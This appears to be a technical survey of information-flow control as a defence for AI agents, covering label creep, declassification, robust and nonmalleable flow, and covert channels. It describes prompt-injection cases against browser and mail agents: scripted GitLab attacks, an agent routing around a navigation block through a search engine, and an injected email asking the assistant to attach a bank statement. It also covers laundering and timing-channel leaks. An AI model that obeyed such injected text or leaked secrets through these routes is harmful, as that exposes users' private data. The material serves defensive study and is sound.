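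The first version tracked only the read-writable set. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, several weeks later, that Gemini in Chrome could still read frames from other origins. They also found it unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker says Google tests the agent with automated attacks, but gives no success rates.

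Origin sets also let an agent do anything on a site where it may write. Meng and colleagues built a research system, ceLLMate, to restrict individual actions. Controlling clicks is difficult because the same click can read a message or delete it, depending on the page. When they blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it got there through a search engine. ceLLMate therefore checks the requests the browser sends to websites. Each site's developers publish an *agent sitemap* that translates requests into actions, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. For each task, a language model chooses the narrowest suitable rules from a prepared list, using only the user's instructions and the rules' descriptions. A rule might allow one order of up to $50. The user then confirms the choice. ceLLMate also blocks requests to unrelated sites.

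The models chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks in each category. They did less well on shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a price limit, where they got both the rules and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They wrote scripts for 12 attacks on GitLab, another code-sharing site, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and made page navigation 7.25% to 15% slower. Every attack needed a forbidden action, so the test shows that the enforcement works but provides little evidence about the misuse of permitted actions. For example, if the agent may comment on an issue, ceLLMate doesn't check whether the comment contains a secret.

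SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built, tracks data by labelling whatever the agent reads with its origin. It requests the user's approval before the agent writes that data to a different origin. This stopped every leak in their tests and added less than 6% to running time. But SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to identify which earlier data went into each new piece of text. GPT-5.4 identified the origins accurately, though a model under an attacker's influence might not. Labelling everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited would avoid that risk, but would produce many more of these requests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that people stop paying attention to frequent prompts.

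### Different labels on the same page

An online shop's page can contain the shop's prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card details, all from one origin. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that an origin boundary is therefore the wrong protection for agents. It doesn't stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site, and it interrupts legitimate work, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a notes application.

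In SPIDES, site operators label each part of a page on sites that the user trusts. One label records whether the operator vouches for the content, and another lists the origins that may receive it. On a product page, for example, the agent sees the price, but a customer review appears only as a placeholder such as `[var_2]`. A second model with no tools can process the hidden text. If the agent itself opens the review, its integrity label drops, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy. It then needs the user's approval to click or submit anything on a trusted site, where the user may have an account.

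Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 artificial websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For most attacks, they assumed that any malicious instruction the model read would take control of it. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks but needed an average of 1.84 approvals per task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

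The artificial sites had correct labels throughout, but real sites may not. SPIDES also lists whole origins as recipients, so it can't always distinguish a private message from a public comment on the same site. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. CSP required less work from website operators, but most of the policies they wrote in its early years did not work.

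## What happens when labels only accumulate?

If opening a stranger's review lowers a browser agent's integrity label, reading something more trustworthy afterwards doesn't restore it. The same is true in any system that combines labels with the join, because the join of two labels is never less restrictive than either of them. An operation can therefore raise a secrecy label but never lower it. *Label creep* is the resulting build-up of restrictive labels, until most data and processes are too restricted to use.

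### Five reads

Suppose Amy, Ben and Chloe share an assistant that runs as a single process. Amy asks it to arrange a meeting with a temp agency. Each file has a list of permitted readers, and the assistant may send its output only to people allowed to read everything it has read so far.

| The assistant reads | Who may read that file | Who may receive the assistant's output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
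| The agency's public price list | Anyone | Anyone |
| The agency's quotation | Amy, Ben, Chloe, the agency | Amy, Ben, Chloe, the agency |
| The project budget | Amy, Ben, Chloe | Amy, Ben, Chloe |
| The salary list | Amy, Chloe | Amy, Chloe |
| Ben's private calendar | Ben | Nobody |

After the third read, the assistant can't send the agency a date for the meeting, although a date reveals nothing about the budget. After the fifth, it can't even answer Amy. Reading the files in another order would change when the assistant loses the ability to message each recipient, but not the final label.

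Integrity creeps in the same way. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, the assistant falls to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Suppose the levels run from 4 for the firm's payment rules down to 0 for the open web:

| The assistant reads | Its level afterwards | The most trusted thing it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules | 4 | Bank payments |
| The project budget | 3 | The budget |
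| An email from Ben | 2 | The team's shared notes |
| The agency's quotation | 1 | The folder of outside correspondence |
| A public web page | 0 | Scratch files |

If the assistant had opened the web page first, its label would have dropped to 0 immediately, and rereading the payment rules would not have raised it.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a flow-control system for agents, put both tables into one formula. A label is a pair (*R*, *t*) of permitted readers and a trust level, and reading an item labelled (*R*′, *t*′) changes it to

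(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′)).

With |*U*| possible readers and |*T*| trust levels, the label can become more restrictive at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times, or nine times for five readers and five levels. If a label is too restrictive for some message, provably no further reading can make the message permissible. An agent that runs long enough therefore settles at some label, which may be of no use to anybody.

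### Two problems called label explosion

*Label explosion* sometimes means label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term for the state in which every piece of data is labeled "everything", so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

The term can also refer to the number of labels. If every user, file or website has its own tag, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Fourteen documents with separate tags have 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Long labels take up storage, and they slowed down the Asbestos web server. They are also hard to interpret, since someone who finds forty tags on a file can't easily tell who may read it or whom to ask for its release.

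Reducing the number of tags tends to make creep worse. *SafeFlow* (2026), which controls flows among several cooperating agents, deliberately has only seven labels. Two mark protected sources (sensitive data and credentials), four mark dangerous operations such as sending data outside, and one marks input that tries to override an agent's instructions. An administrator can understand seven labels, but if the budget and the salary list are both labeled as sensitive data, the system can't let Ben see results from one without letting him see results from the other.

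### The older remedies

Tracking smaller units helps when a program handles several kinds of data that it doesn't need to combine. In Jif, a program can keep the salary list in one variable and still send the meeting date from another. But the programmer has to write the labels, and the compiler rejects some harmless programs.

An operating system that labels whole processes can limit label accumulation by splitting the work among more processes. If one process read the salary list and another wrote to the agency, the second would keep its lower label. But the programmer has to divide the application, and features that combine everyone's data stop working, as FlumeWiki's search index did.

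LIO keeps labels from accumulating within one program by moving the secret work into a separate computation with its own label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the idea to agents by wrapping a call to a second agent in LIO's `toLabeled` function. The second agent reads a suspicious web page and returns a sealed result, which the main agent can hold without taking on the page's label.

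An earlier design, Willison's *dual-LLM pattern*, gives untrusted data to a quarantined model without tools and keeps that data away from the model that has them. With labels, the helper can keep its tools, because the flow rules restrict how it may use them after it has read the page. But the main agent must still open the sealed result and accept its label before it can use the result to make a decision.

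The other remedy is deliberate release, through declassification for secrecy or endorsement for integrity. Only this remedy works when the output actually depends on restricted data, and it requires someone to judge correctly when to allow a release. In *SafeFlow*, labels accumulate until an explicit release rule applies, and a model's explanation cannot remove a label.

### Why one model context is a hard case

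Jif can separate two variables because the program's code shows how each affects the output. No such code describes what a language model does with its *context*, which is all the text it receives in one call. *GIF* (Storek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any piece of the input can influence any piece of the output. Without a finer rule, the output must take the union of all the input labels.

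Girrens and Wang apply this rule even to a quarantined model that has no tools. Its output takes the combined label of everything it read and of the conditions under which the program called it. Otherwise, an attacker could get untrusted text treated as trusted by having the model rewrite it.

Agents make label accumulation worse because the surrounding software usually adds each result to the next input. After an agent reads Ben's calendar, the calendar's label applies to every later message, whether or not the model uses the calendar to write it. The software could label each message or web page in the context separately, but that wouldn't show which of them affected a particular answer.

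*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how many of these labels are unnecessary. It studied model calls in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the values the programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, so most of the labels in these calls were justified. An agent's long history probably contains more irrelevant text than a prompt written for a single job, but the study didn't measure that.

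### Removing labels that made no difference

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to find out which documents an answer needed. In one of their examples, an assistant looks up the population of New York City and finds 8.4 million in a trusted source and about 8 million in an untrusted one. It answers 8.4 million. The ordinary rule would label this answer untrusted. Their system instead does the following:

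1. It runs the model on all the documents to get an answer *y*.
2. It picks a less restrictive label *L*′ and keeps only the documents that *L*′ allows, here the trusted source.
3. It measures how much more surprising *y* is to the model without the other documents. The measure is *perplexity*, which is low for text the model finds likely. *L*′ passes if perplexity(*y* | allowed documents) − perplexity(*y* | all documents) ≤ λ, where λ is a chosen tolerance.
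4. It runs the model again on the allowed documents alone and returns the new answer with the label *L*′.

The last step matters because the test in step 3 can be wrong, or an attacker can mislead it. The system discards the original answer, which may contain something from the removed documents, and generates a new one using only documents that *L*′ allows. A mistake in step 3 can therefore make the answer worse, but it can't put untrusted text into an answer labelled trusted.

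Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 test conversations by hand. In 20, the assistant could answer without the untrusted source, and the system found the better label in 17 of these with a small Llama 2 model and 19 with a large one. In the other 20, the answer needed the untrusted source, so no method of this kind could help. A harder test used pairs of news articles. Of its 3,465 questions, 647 allowed a better label, and the system found it for 57% of those with the small model and 39% with the large one, even when it had all the relevant articles.

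The system makes extra model calls to test smaller sets of documents. If data is only trusted or untrusted, it needs to test only one such set, but with many incomparable labels the number of tests can grow exponentially. The search is guaranteed to find all the least restrictive labels only if adding a document never makes the model do worse, which isn't generally true. An attacker can also add distracting material that prevents the label from improving.

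The search can also leak secrets. It reads every document, so whether an answer gets a public label can depend on the secret ones. An outsider who notices which answers arrive could learn something about the secret documents. Choosing the label before retrieving anything would avoid this. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the search is then unnecessary, because the system can retrieve only the documents that the label allows.

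Xu and colleagues keep the original answer and remove the labels of inputs that apparently didn't affect it. Their tool, Sightline, examines the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. They prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But every input receives at least a little attention, and they also prove that faint attention doesn't rule out an effect. So they set the tool's threshold using examples with known answers. When they allowed Sightline to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary ones, depending on the model.

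A missed flow here leaves restricted data in the answer with too low a label. In Siddiqui's system, the second run prevents this. The 1% is also an average over calls that resemble the examples, and an attacker would look for unusual ones.

GIF estimates how strongly small changes in part of the input affect the output, and its guarantee covers only these changes. Xu and colleagues show that this kind of measure can fall to nearly zero when a model is nearly certain of its answer. A yes-or-no decision can depend entirely on one document and still barely respond to small changes in it.

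### How much the arrangement of agents helps

Dividing work among several agents gives each a separate context and label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit with a simulator that contains no language model. Each simulated task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. Certain calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent that makes such a call, or passes on its result, keeps the label for the rest of the task. The paper uses the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it as a proxy for lost usefulness.

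The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each, at first with five agents. The layouts included a mesh, where every agent can contact every other, a ring, a star with a central coordinator, and a hierarchy. In a star, results pass through the coordinator, which picks up their labels and spreads them. With four sensitive calls, the mesh matched an ideal layout that had direct links wherever a task needed them. The star lost about five percentage points more than the ideal, the hierarchy about four, and the ring about three.

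Across nine layouts, density (the fraction of possible links present) had a rank correlation of −0.96 with lost usefulness. Denser layouts almost always lost less usefulness, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much less, and nine layouts is a small sample.

Increasing the number of agents from five to 20 also reduced the loss, but it added links to monitor, from 10 to 190 in a mesh. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout. Even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, because some calls need sensitive results. Gregory and colleagues conclude that structure alone can't prevent the loss and that agents also need declassification.

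The simulator probably overstates how many calls would be lost in practice, since it counts every call under a sensitive label as a loss, and many of these would be allowed. It also assumes that agents never drop a label. But the conclusion follows from the join rule and doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

### Reading in a disposable branch

APPA keeps the join rule but gives the agent ways to continue after a refusal. Before each tool call, it works out what the agent's label would be afterwards. It can therefore refuse a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, which a check of the current label would allow. When APPA refuses a call, it lists the available options. The agent might complete a required earlier step, ask an authority to approve that exact call once, or use a registered tool to remove the sensitive parts.

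The agent can also do the reading in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of itself. The copy starts with the parent's label, because a clean label would let it leak secrets the parent had already read. Its label then changes without affecting the parent's. Suppose a support agent needs to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. The child reads the report and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component name, in a format the parent fixed beforehand. The format allows no free text, so instructions in the report never enter the parent's context.

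Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that they designed to exercise its features. Across three current models, it completed 88% to 90% of runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then removed individual features while running GPT-5.6 Luna, leaving the flow rules in place:

| Version of APPA | Runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 0 |
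| Without child branches | 56.5% | 0 |
| Without the suggested ways forward | 35% | 0 |

The flow rules blocked every attack in all three versions, so the extra features restored usefulness that the rules alone would have reduced. On AgentThreatBench, which other researchers wrote, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of runs, compared with 83% to 98% for unprotected agents. Some of APPA's failures occurred because the scorer required an exact phrase and rejected a correct answer in APPA's fixed form.

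A malicious bug report can still make the child return "critical" for a trivial fault, because the form restricts the kind of value the child can return but doesn't ensure that the value is true. For the parent to keep its high integrity label, whoever installs APPA must decide to trust the returned severity, and that decision becomes part of the trusted computing base. Secrets require a similar decision, because even a choice from a short list can reveal something about a confidential file. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore promise that an authority has approved every exception and that a log records it, but "not general noninterference".

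## When is it safe to release a secret on purpose?

Because of label creep, some data can be released only through a deliberate exception, and someone has to judge whether each exception releases only what it should. The standard example is a login program, which can't satisfy noninterference because its answer depends on the password. Even a failed attempt reveals something, since a wrong guess at a four-digit PIN rules out one of 10,000 possibilities. Noninterference rejects both this program and one that prints the whole password, although most people would call only the first one secure.

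### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the many competing definitions of safe release by four questions: what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that addresses only one of these questions leaves the system open to attack.

| Question | Example policy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What? | A shop may log four digits of a customer's card number | An attacker asks for different digits at each purchase and collects the whole number |
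| Who? | Only a label's owner may relax it, as in Jif | An attacker influences what the owner's program releases |
| Where? | Secrets may leave only through the password-checking routine | An attacker passes some other secret to the routine as if it were a password |
| When? | A company may release a software key only after payment | The program leaks a second secret after the payment, when the definition no longer applies |

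The speed of release matters too, since enough guesses reveal the whole password. Under a definition that considers only what someone could eventually learn, answering guesses is the same as printing the password. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore include limits on speed under "when", such as a guarantee that no attacker can learn the whole secret in polynomial time.

### Delimited release

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers precisely define what a program may release. It may release secret information only through *escape hatches*, the expressions that the programmer marks with `declassify`. A program satisfies *delimited release* if it produces the same public results from any two starting memory states that have the same public data and give every escape hatch the same value.

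A payroll program for two employees might publish their average salary:

`avg := declassify((h1 + h2) / 2)`

Suppose the salaries are 40,000 and 90,000 in one starting state and swapped in another. The average is 65,000 in both, so an outsider can't tell who earns more. If someone then adds the line `h2 := h1` at the start of the program, the published "average" becomes the first employee's exact salary, which is 40,000 in the first state and 90,000 in the second. The escape hatch had the same value in both starting states, but the public results differ, so delimited release rejects the program. This is a *laundering attack*, in which a program uses a legitimate declassification to release a different secret.

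Laundering can also reveal a secret one bit at a time. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it contains enough money for a purchase and, if it does, subtracts the price. A loop could try prices of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn. If the wallet holds 13, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, and the prices that got a yes add up to 13. Delimited release rejects this loop because the loop changes the price and the balance between questions.

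A compiler can enforce delimited release by rejecting any program that changes a variable before declassifying an expression that contains it. This rule also rejects some safe programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then declassifies the result, which reveals less than the original number would.

Delimited release can't express a policy of releasing either of two secrets but not both. It also doesn't account for how hard a calculation is to reverse. If the programmer declassifies a hash of a password, and no other password has the same hash, any two starting states with the same hash must have the same password, so the definition allows the program to print the password itself.

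### Sanity checks for definitions

Sabelfeld and Sands propose several principles for testing a definition of safe release:

- *Semantic consistency.* Replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code doesn't change whether the program counts as secure.
- *Conservativity.* A program without declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.
- *Monotonicity of release.* Adding a declassification can't make a secure program insecure.
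- *Non-occlusion.* A declassification can't hide another leak.

An earlier definition that Sands had co-written violated monotonicity. It assumed that an attacker could see whenever a program declassified something. Neither branch of `if h = 42 then l := declassify(l) else l := l` changes anything, but under this assumption the declassification reveals that *h* is 42. Removing the declassification makes the program secure.

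Sabelfeld and Sands invent a naive rule to illustrate occlusion. It counts a program as secure if, for any two runs with the same public inputs, either the runs look the same to an outsider or at least one of them declassifies something. This rule satisfies the first three principles, but it also accepts a program that declassifies the average salary and then copies someone's diary to a public file, because the legitimate release alone is enough to satisfy the rule.

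Delimited release has a milder form of this problem. In `if true then l := h*h else l := declassify(h*h)`, the second branch never runs, but its escape hatch still permits the first branch to leak `h*h`. Sabelfeld and Sands treat a definition's failure to satisfy a principle as a warning to investigate, and don't insist that every definition satisfy every principle.

### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers proposed *robust declassification* in 2001 to deal with attackers who can influence a program as well as observe it. It requires that such an attacker cannot affect what the program releases or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, applies the idea to programs that contain untrusted data and code, which the attacker may change.

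Let *P*[*a*] be the program under attack *a*, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two possible values of its secrets. *P* is robust if, for every pair of attacks *a* and *a*′ and every *h*₁ and *h*₂:

if *P*[*a*] looks the same to the attacker with *h*₁ and *h*₂, then *P*[*a*′] does too.

The definition compares four runs, one for each combination of attack and secret. Under this definition, an active attacker learns no more than one who only watches. A reviewer can then check what the program releases when nobody attacks it, without imagining every possible attack.

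Suppose a clinic's website shows patients their records:

```
n := request.record
page := declassify(records[n])
```

The record number comes from the request, so anyone can set it. Take two databases that differ only in record 7. An attacker who requests record 3 sees the same page from both databases. An attacker who requests record 7 sees different pages, so the program isn't robust. The repair is to take the number from a trusted source:

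```
n := session.patient
page := declassify(records[n])
```

Here the login code has set `session.patient`, and nothing in the request can change which record the program releases.

Myers and colleagues enforce robustness with a compile-time check. A program may declassify only trusted data, and untrusted data must not affect whether the program reaches the declassification. An earlier version by Zdancewic checked only the second condition, so it accepted a program that used untrusted data to choose between two secrets in a branch and declassified the chosen one after the branch ended. In the web applications that Chong and colleagues wrote in Jif, each release needed the owner's authority and had to meet a robustness condition.

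However, robustness doesn't limit how much a program releases. If the clinic's site published every record to everyone, it would still be robust, because no attacker could change what was released. The clinic needs a separate policy on what to release.

### Endorsement

The repaired website still depends on untrusted input, because the login code sets `session.patient` from a name and password that a stranger typed. At some point the website has to treat that input as trusted. This step is called endorsement, and strict robustness does not allow it.

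Myers and colleagues describe a business that sells two confidential reports. The customer chooses which report the program releases, so the program isn't robust, but the seller doesn't care which one a paying customer takes. The programmer can mark the choice with `endorse`. The relaxed definition, *qualified robustness*, treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything, so the attacker's influence over it no longer counts as a violation. However, qualified robustness fails the non-occlusion test.

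The compiler also restricts where a program may endorse data. In the following code, an attacker controls both `x` and `z`:

```
if x then y := endorse(z)
if y then out := declassify(secret)
```

The compiler rejects the first line because the attacker can decide whether the endorsement happens, and therefore whether the program releases the secret.

Even an endorsement at a trusted point can defeat the purpose of robustness. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with the password checker, which receives a guess, endorses it, compares it with the password and declassifies the answer. If the programmer labels the guess secret, a seemingly prudent choice, hostile code can pass the stored password as the guess, because copying one secret into another breaks no flow rule. The checker reports that the guess is correct, and the attacker gets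 in without knowing the password.

The same mistake can ruin a sealed-bid auction. Alice bids 100, and the auctioneer labels both bids so that nobody can read either without the consent of both bidders. Bob's program can't show him Alice's bid, but it can calculate her bid plus one and submit the result, since his bid has the same restrictive label. The auctioneer endorses both bids and announces that Bob has won with 101. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) point out in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that the stricter secrecy label makes the auction less secure. If Alice's bid had only her own label, the compiler would not let Bob's bid depend on it.

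### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues add a second rule, *transparent endorsement*, under which a program may endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Bob couldn't have read a bid calculated from Alice's, so the auctioneer may not endorse it. Likewise, the checker may endorse a guess only if the guess's label allows the person logging in to read it, and the stored password can't flow into a variable with that label.

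Together with robust declassification, this rule gives *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where a *malleable* encryption scheme lets someone turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning without being able to read either. With only two levels of secrecy and two of trust, the combined rules are short:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | No release needed | The program may endorse it |
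| Secret | The program may declassify it | The program may do neither |

Data that is both secret and untrusted is dangerous because an attacker may have built it from secrets they can't read. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate this with an older example. A program generates a random secret bit *x*, shows it to a user with access to secrets, reads a bit *y* from that user, and publishes *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The random bit is supposed to hide *y*. But the user can send *y* = *z* ⊕ *x*, where *z* is a bit of some other secret. The program then publishes *x* ⊕ *z* ⊕ *x*, which is *z*. To publish the result under robust declassification, the program must first endorse *y*, and transparent endorsement forbids that because *y* is secret.

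*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) presents a language that permits some endorsements while keeping a form of robust declassification. But an attacker who can influence a secret input to a program in that language may still affect how much the program reveals.

The 2017 definition of nonmalleable flow relied on marking each declassification and endorsement in the record of a run, so it depended partly on how the programmer had written the program. Kanniwadi and Myers replace it with a comparison between two kinds of attacker. A real attacker can change untrusted data using secrets they can't read, as Bob did, while an ideal attacker can't. A program is secure if, for every real attacker, some ideal attacker could have produced the same behaviour. The auction fails this test because no bidder who doesn't know Alice's bid could reliably beat it by one. Kanniwadi and Myers also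 built a type system that enforces the property, with a machine-checked proof.

### Which file does the mail assistant send?

Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to answer a supplier's message and attach whatever file the supplier needs, and that we compare its replies from two mailboxes that differ only in the user's bank statement. The replies are the same if the message asks for a delivery schedule, but they differ if it contains an injected instruction to attach the bank statement. In the second case the assistant violates robustness, because the sender has chosen which secret it releases.

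This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the message contains an instruction, because a misleading question that leads the assistant to pick the bank statement violates robustness just as a command does. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study such attacks, which use ordinary requests and no prompt injection. They argue that a model can't reliably protect a secret if it decides whether to release it by judging text that the adversary controls. In their system, FlowSeal, software outside the agent's context checks every attempt to write or share data. A language model still compares the protected records with the proposed output, but it doesn't see the conversation.

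The attachment can be made safe in the same way as for the clinic. If the user names the file and the recipient before the assistant opens the message, the message can't change which file is sent or who receives it. The text of the reply is harder to make safe. If one model reads both the supplier's message and the user's private mail, whatever it writes is secret and untrusted under the cautious rule that output takes the labels of all its inputs. Nonmalleable flow would then forbid the software from declassifying or endorsing the reply. The designer would have to keep the private mail away from the model that writes to the supplier, or make an exception.

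### What a user's approval adds

The usual exception is to ask the user. Her approval declassifies the file and endorses the assistant's choice of it. But the supplier's message may have determined whether the assistant asks her, which file it proposes and how it describes that file. This resembles the code in which the attacker controls both `x` and `z`, and the compiler would reject the endorsement.

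Even if the user reads an approval request carefully, her approval helps only if she uses information that didn't come from the message. She may know that a supplier has no use for her bank statement, but she can't apply that knowledge if the request reads "Send the document the supplier needs?", so her approval adds almost no protection. It adds more if trusted software shows her the actual file and address instead of the model's description.

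*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for agents, ties each approval to release highly sensitive data to the exact content, the recipient and the versions of the source files, and lets the agent use that approval only once. An attacker therefore can't swap the file after the user approves, or reuse her approval for a second message. These checks don't help if she approves the wrong file, so Zhang counts the user as part of the trusted computing base whenever the system accepts her approval.

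In Agent libOS, an approval also can't give the agent a capability it lacks, and permission to release a secret doesn't make untrusted data trustworthy. Suppose the user lets the assistant forward the fraudulent invoice to her accounts department. The attacker's account number keeps its low integrity label, so a payment tool that requires a higher one would still refuse it. Anyone endorsing the number would first have to confirm it with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

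## Can information escape through channels that carry no label?

Approval requests and label checks cover only the messages that a system recognises as messages. A program can also signal through things nobody labels, such as how busy it keeps the machine. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. If the program works badly, the wrong results are evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, the customer usually sees no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*, and sorted the escape routes into three kinds:

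- *Storage channels* use anything the operating system keeps that the program can change and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* carry information the owner is supposed to receive. The program could hide some of the customer's data in the amount of its bill.
- *Covert channels* are not meant for communication at all. The program could vary its use of the disk, and an outsider could measure how much the machine slows down.

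Later authors use "covert channel" for storage channels too, and call the third kind *timing channels*.

Some storage channels are hard to recognise. For example, a system might stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. A confined program that may only read the file can then send a bit by opening it or leaving it closed, and an outsider can receive the bit by trying to write to the file. The system can prevent this by giving the reader a private copy when somebody else wants to write.

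For the other two kinds of channel, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what an outsider will observe. The customer fixes the bill, as with a purchase order, and the system makes the program's use of the machine match a set pattern, slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses where necessary. Since this can be inefficient, he suggested limiting the rate of leakage instead for customers who can accept some.

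### Measuring a leak

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, works through an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with military-style labels. The system kept a table of fixed size for the files in use. A secret program could fill the last slot to send a 1 or free it to send a 0. An unclassified program then tried to open a file, and failed if the table was full. The channel's *bandwidth*, the number of bits it carries per second, is roughly

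*B* = 1 / (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ + 2*T*꜀).

Here *T*ₛ is the average time to set the signal, *T*ᵣ the time to read it and prepare for the next one, and *T*꜀ the time the processor takes to switch between the two programs. On an IBM PS/2 these were 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, so each bit took 21.15 milliseconds and the channel carried about 47 bits a second. Another channel on the same machine, which depended on whether a directory was empty, carried only 0.57 bits a second, because deleting a directory could take three seconds. Both figures assume that nobody else is using the machine.

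A timing channel can use the processor. Two programs that share it agree on a series of times. At each one, the program with access to the secret runs to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0, and the other program notices whether it had to wait. Gligor gives rates of 5 to 300 bits a second for such channels on fast workstations of the time, though other programs' activity made the channels hard to use.

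### What the Orange Book required

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and adopted a revised version as a standard in 1985. It graded systems from D, the lowest class, to A1.

| Class | What the developer had to do about covert channels |
|---|---|
| Below B2 | Nothing |
| B2 | Search thoroughly for storage channels, determine each one's maximum bandwidth, and make the system able to record their use |
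| B3 | Search for timing channels too, and determine their bandwidths |
| A1 | Also use formal methods in the analysis |

The book didn't require developers to eliminate every channel. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls more than 100 bits a second "high", because many terminals ran at about that speed. It considers less than 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, and recommends being able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1. How much protection these limits give depends on the size of the secret:

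| Secret | At 100 bits a second | At 1 bit a second | At 0.1 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN (about 13 bits) | 0.13 seconds | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 128-bit key | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Satellite image of 512 × 512 bytes | 6 hours | 24 days | 8 months |

Gligor criticises the fixed limits for this reason. A program could leak a 64-bit session key at 0.1 bits a second in under 11 minutes, and the key might stay in use for eight hours. But a channel of 10,000 bits a second might be tolerable for a collection of 10,000 crop images, since an hour's use would release less than 0.2% of the collection.

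### Finding the channels

Kemmerer's *shared resource matrix*, published in 1983, gives analysts a systematic way to search. Each row is an operation that programs can request, and each column is a property of something they share. The analyst marks whether the operation reads the property (R) or modifies it (M). A simplified matrix for the two Secure Xenix storage channels might look like this:

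| Operation | Free slots in the file table | Whether a directory is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | R, M | |
| Close a file | M | |
| Create a file | R, M | M |
| Delete a directory | | R |

The analyst then adds indirect reads. If an operation reads a property that the system set according to a second property, the operation also reads the second. Any column with both an R and an M is a candidate channel. The analyst discards it if the labels permit the flow anyway, if the receiver would learn nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same process. For each remaining candidate, the analyst looks for a sequence of operations that sends a bit.

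This method works even on a system described only in plain English, but its results depend on the quality of the description. A matrix built from Xenix manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one property and a third for another, compared with an analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. Analysing the source code by hand took two programmer-years. Automatic flow analysis produced too many false alarms, much like the compile-time checks on Java. One tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

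### Slowing the channels down

Developers can remove some channels by giving each security level its own share of a resource, such as a separate file table, but this wastes whatever a level doesn't use. They can't divide every resource this way, so Digital's VAX security kernel used *fuzzy time*, which randomises the relationship between real time and the time that programs can observe. Programs then lack the precise clock they need to read a timing signal accurately. Gligor reports that fuzzy time slowed the system by only 5% to 6%.

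The *pump*, which Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory described in 1993, limits leaks through the timing of acknowledgements when an unclassified system sends messages to a secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements to know its messages arrived, but the secret system could leak information by varying how quickly it sends them. A trusted buffer between the two systems therefore accepts each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay. The average delay follows the secret system's recent speed so the buffer doesn't overflow. Delivery stays reliable and reasonably fast, but the pump adds a trusted component, and gradual changes in the average delay can still carry a little information.

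Adding noise reduces a channel's bandwidth, but a program that runs for long enough can still leak any amount of information. *Predictive mitigation*, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed in 2010, limits the total leakage much more tightly. A trusted component holds a program's messages and releases them on a schedule fixed in advance. As long as a message is ready for every scheduled release, the timing reveals nothing. When one isn't, the component switches to a slower schedule, and an observer learns only the time of the switch.

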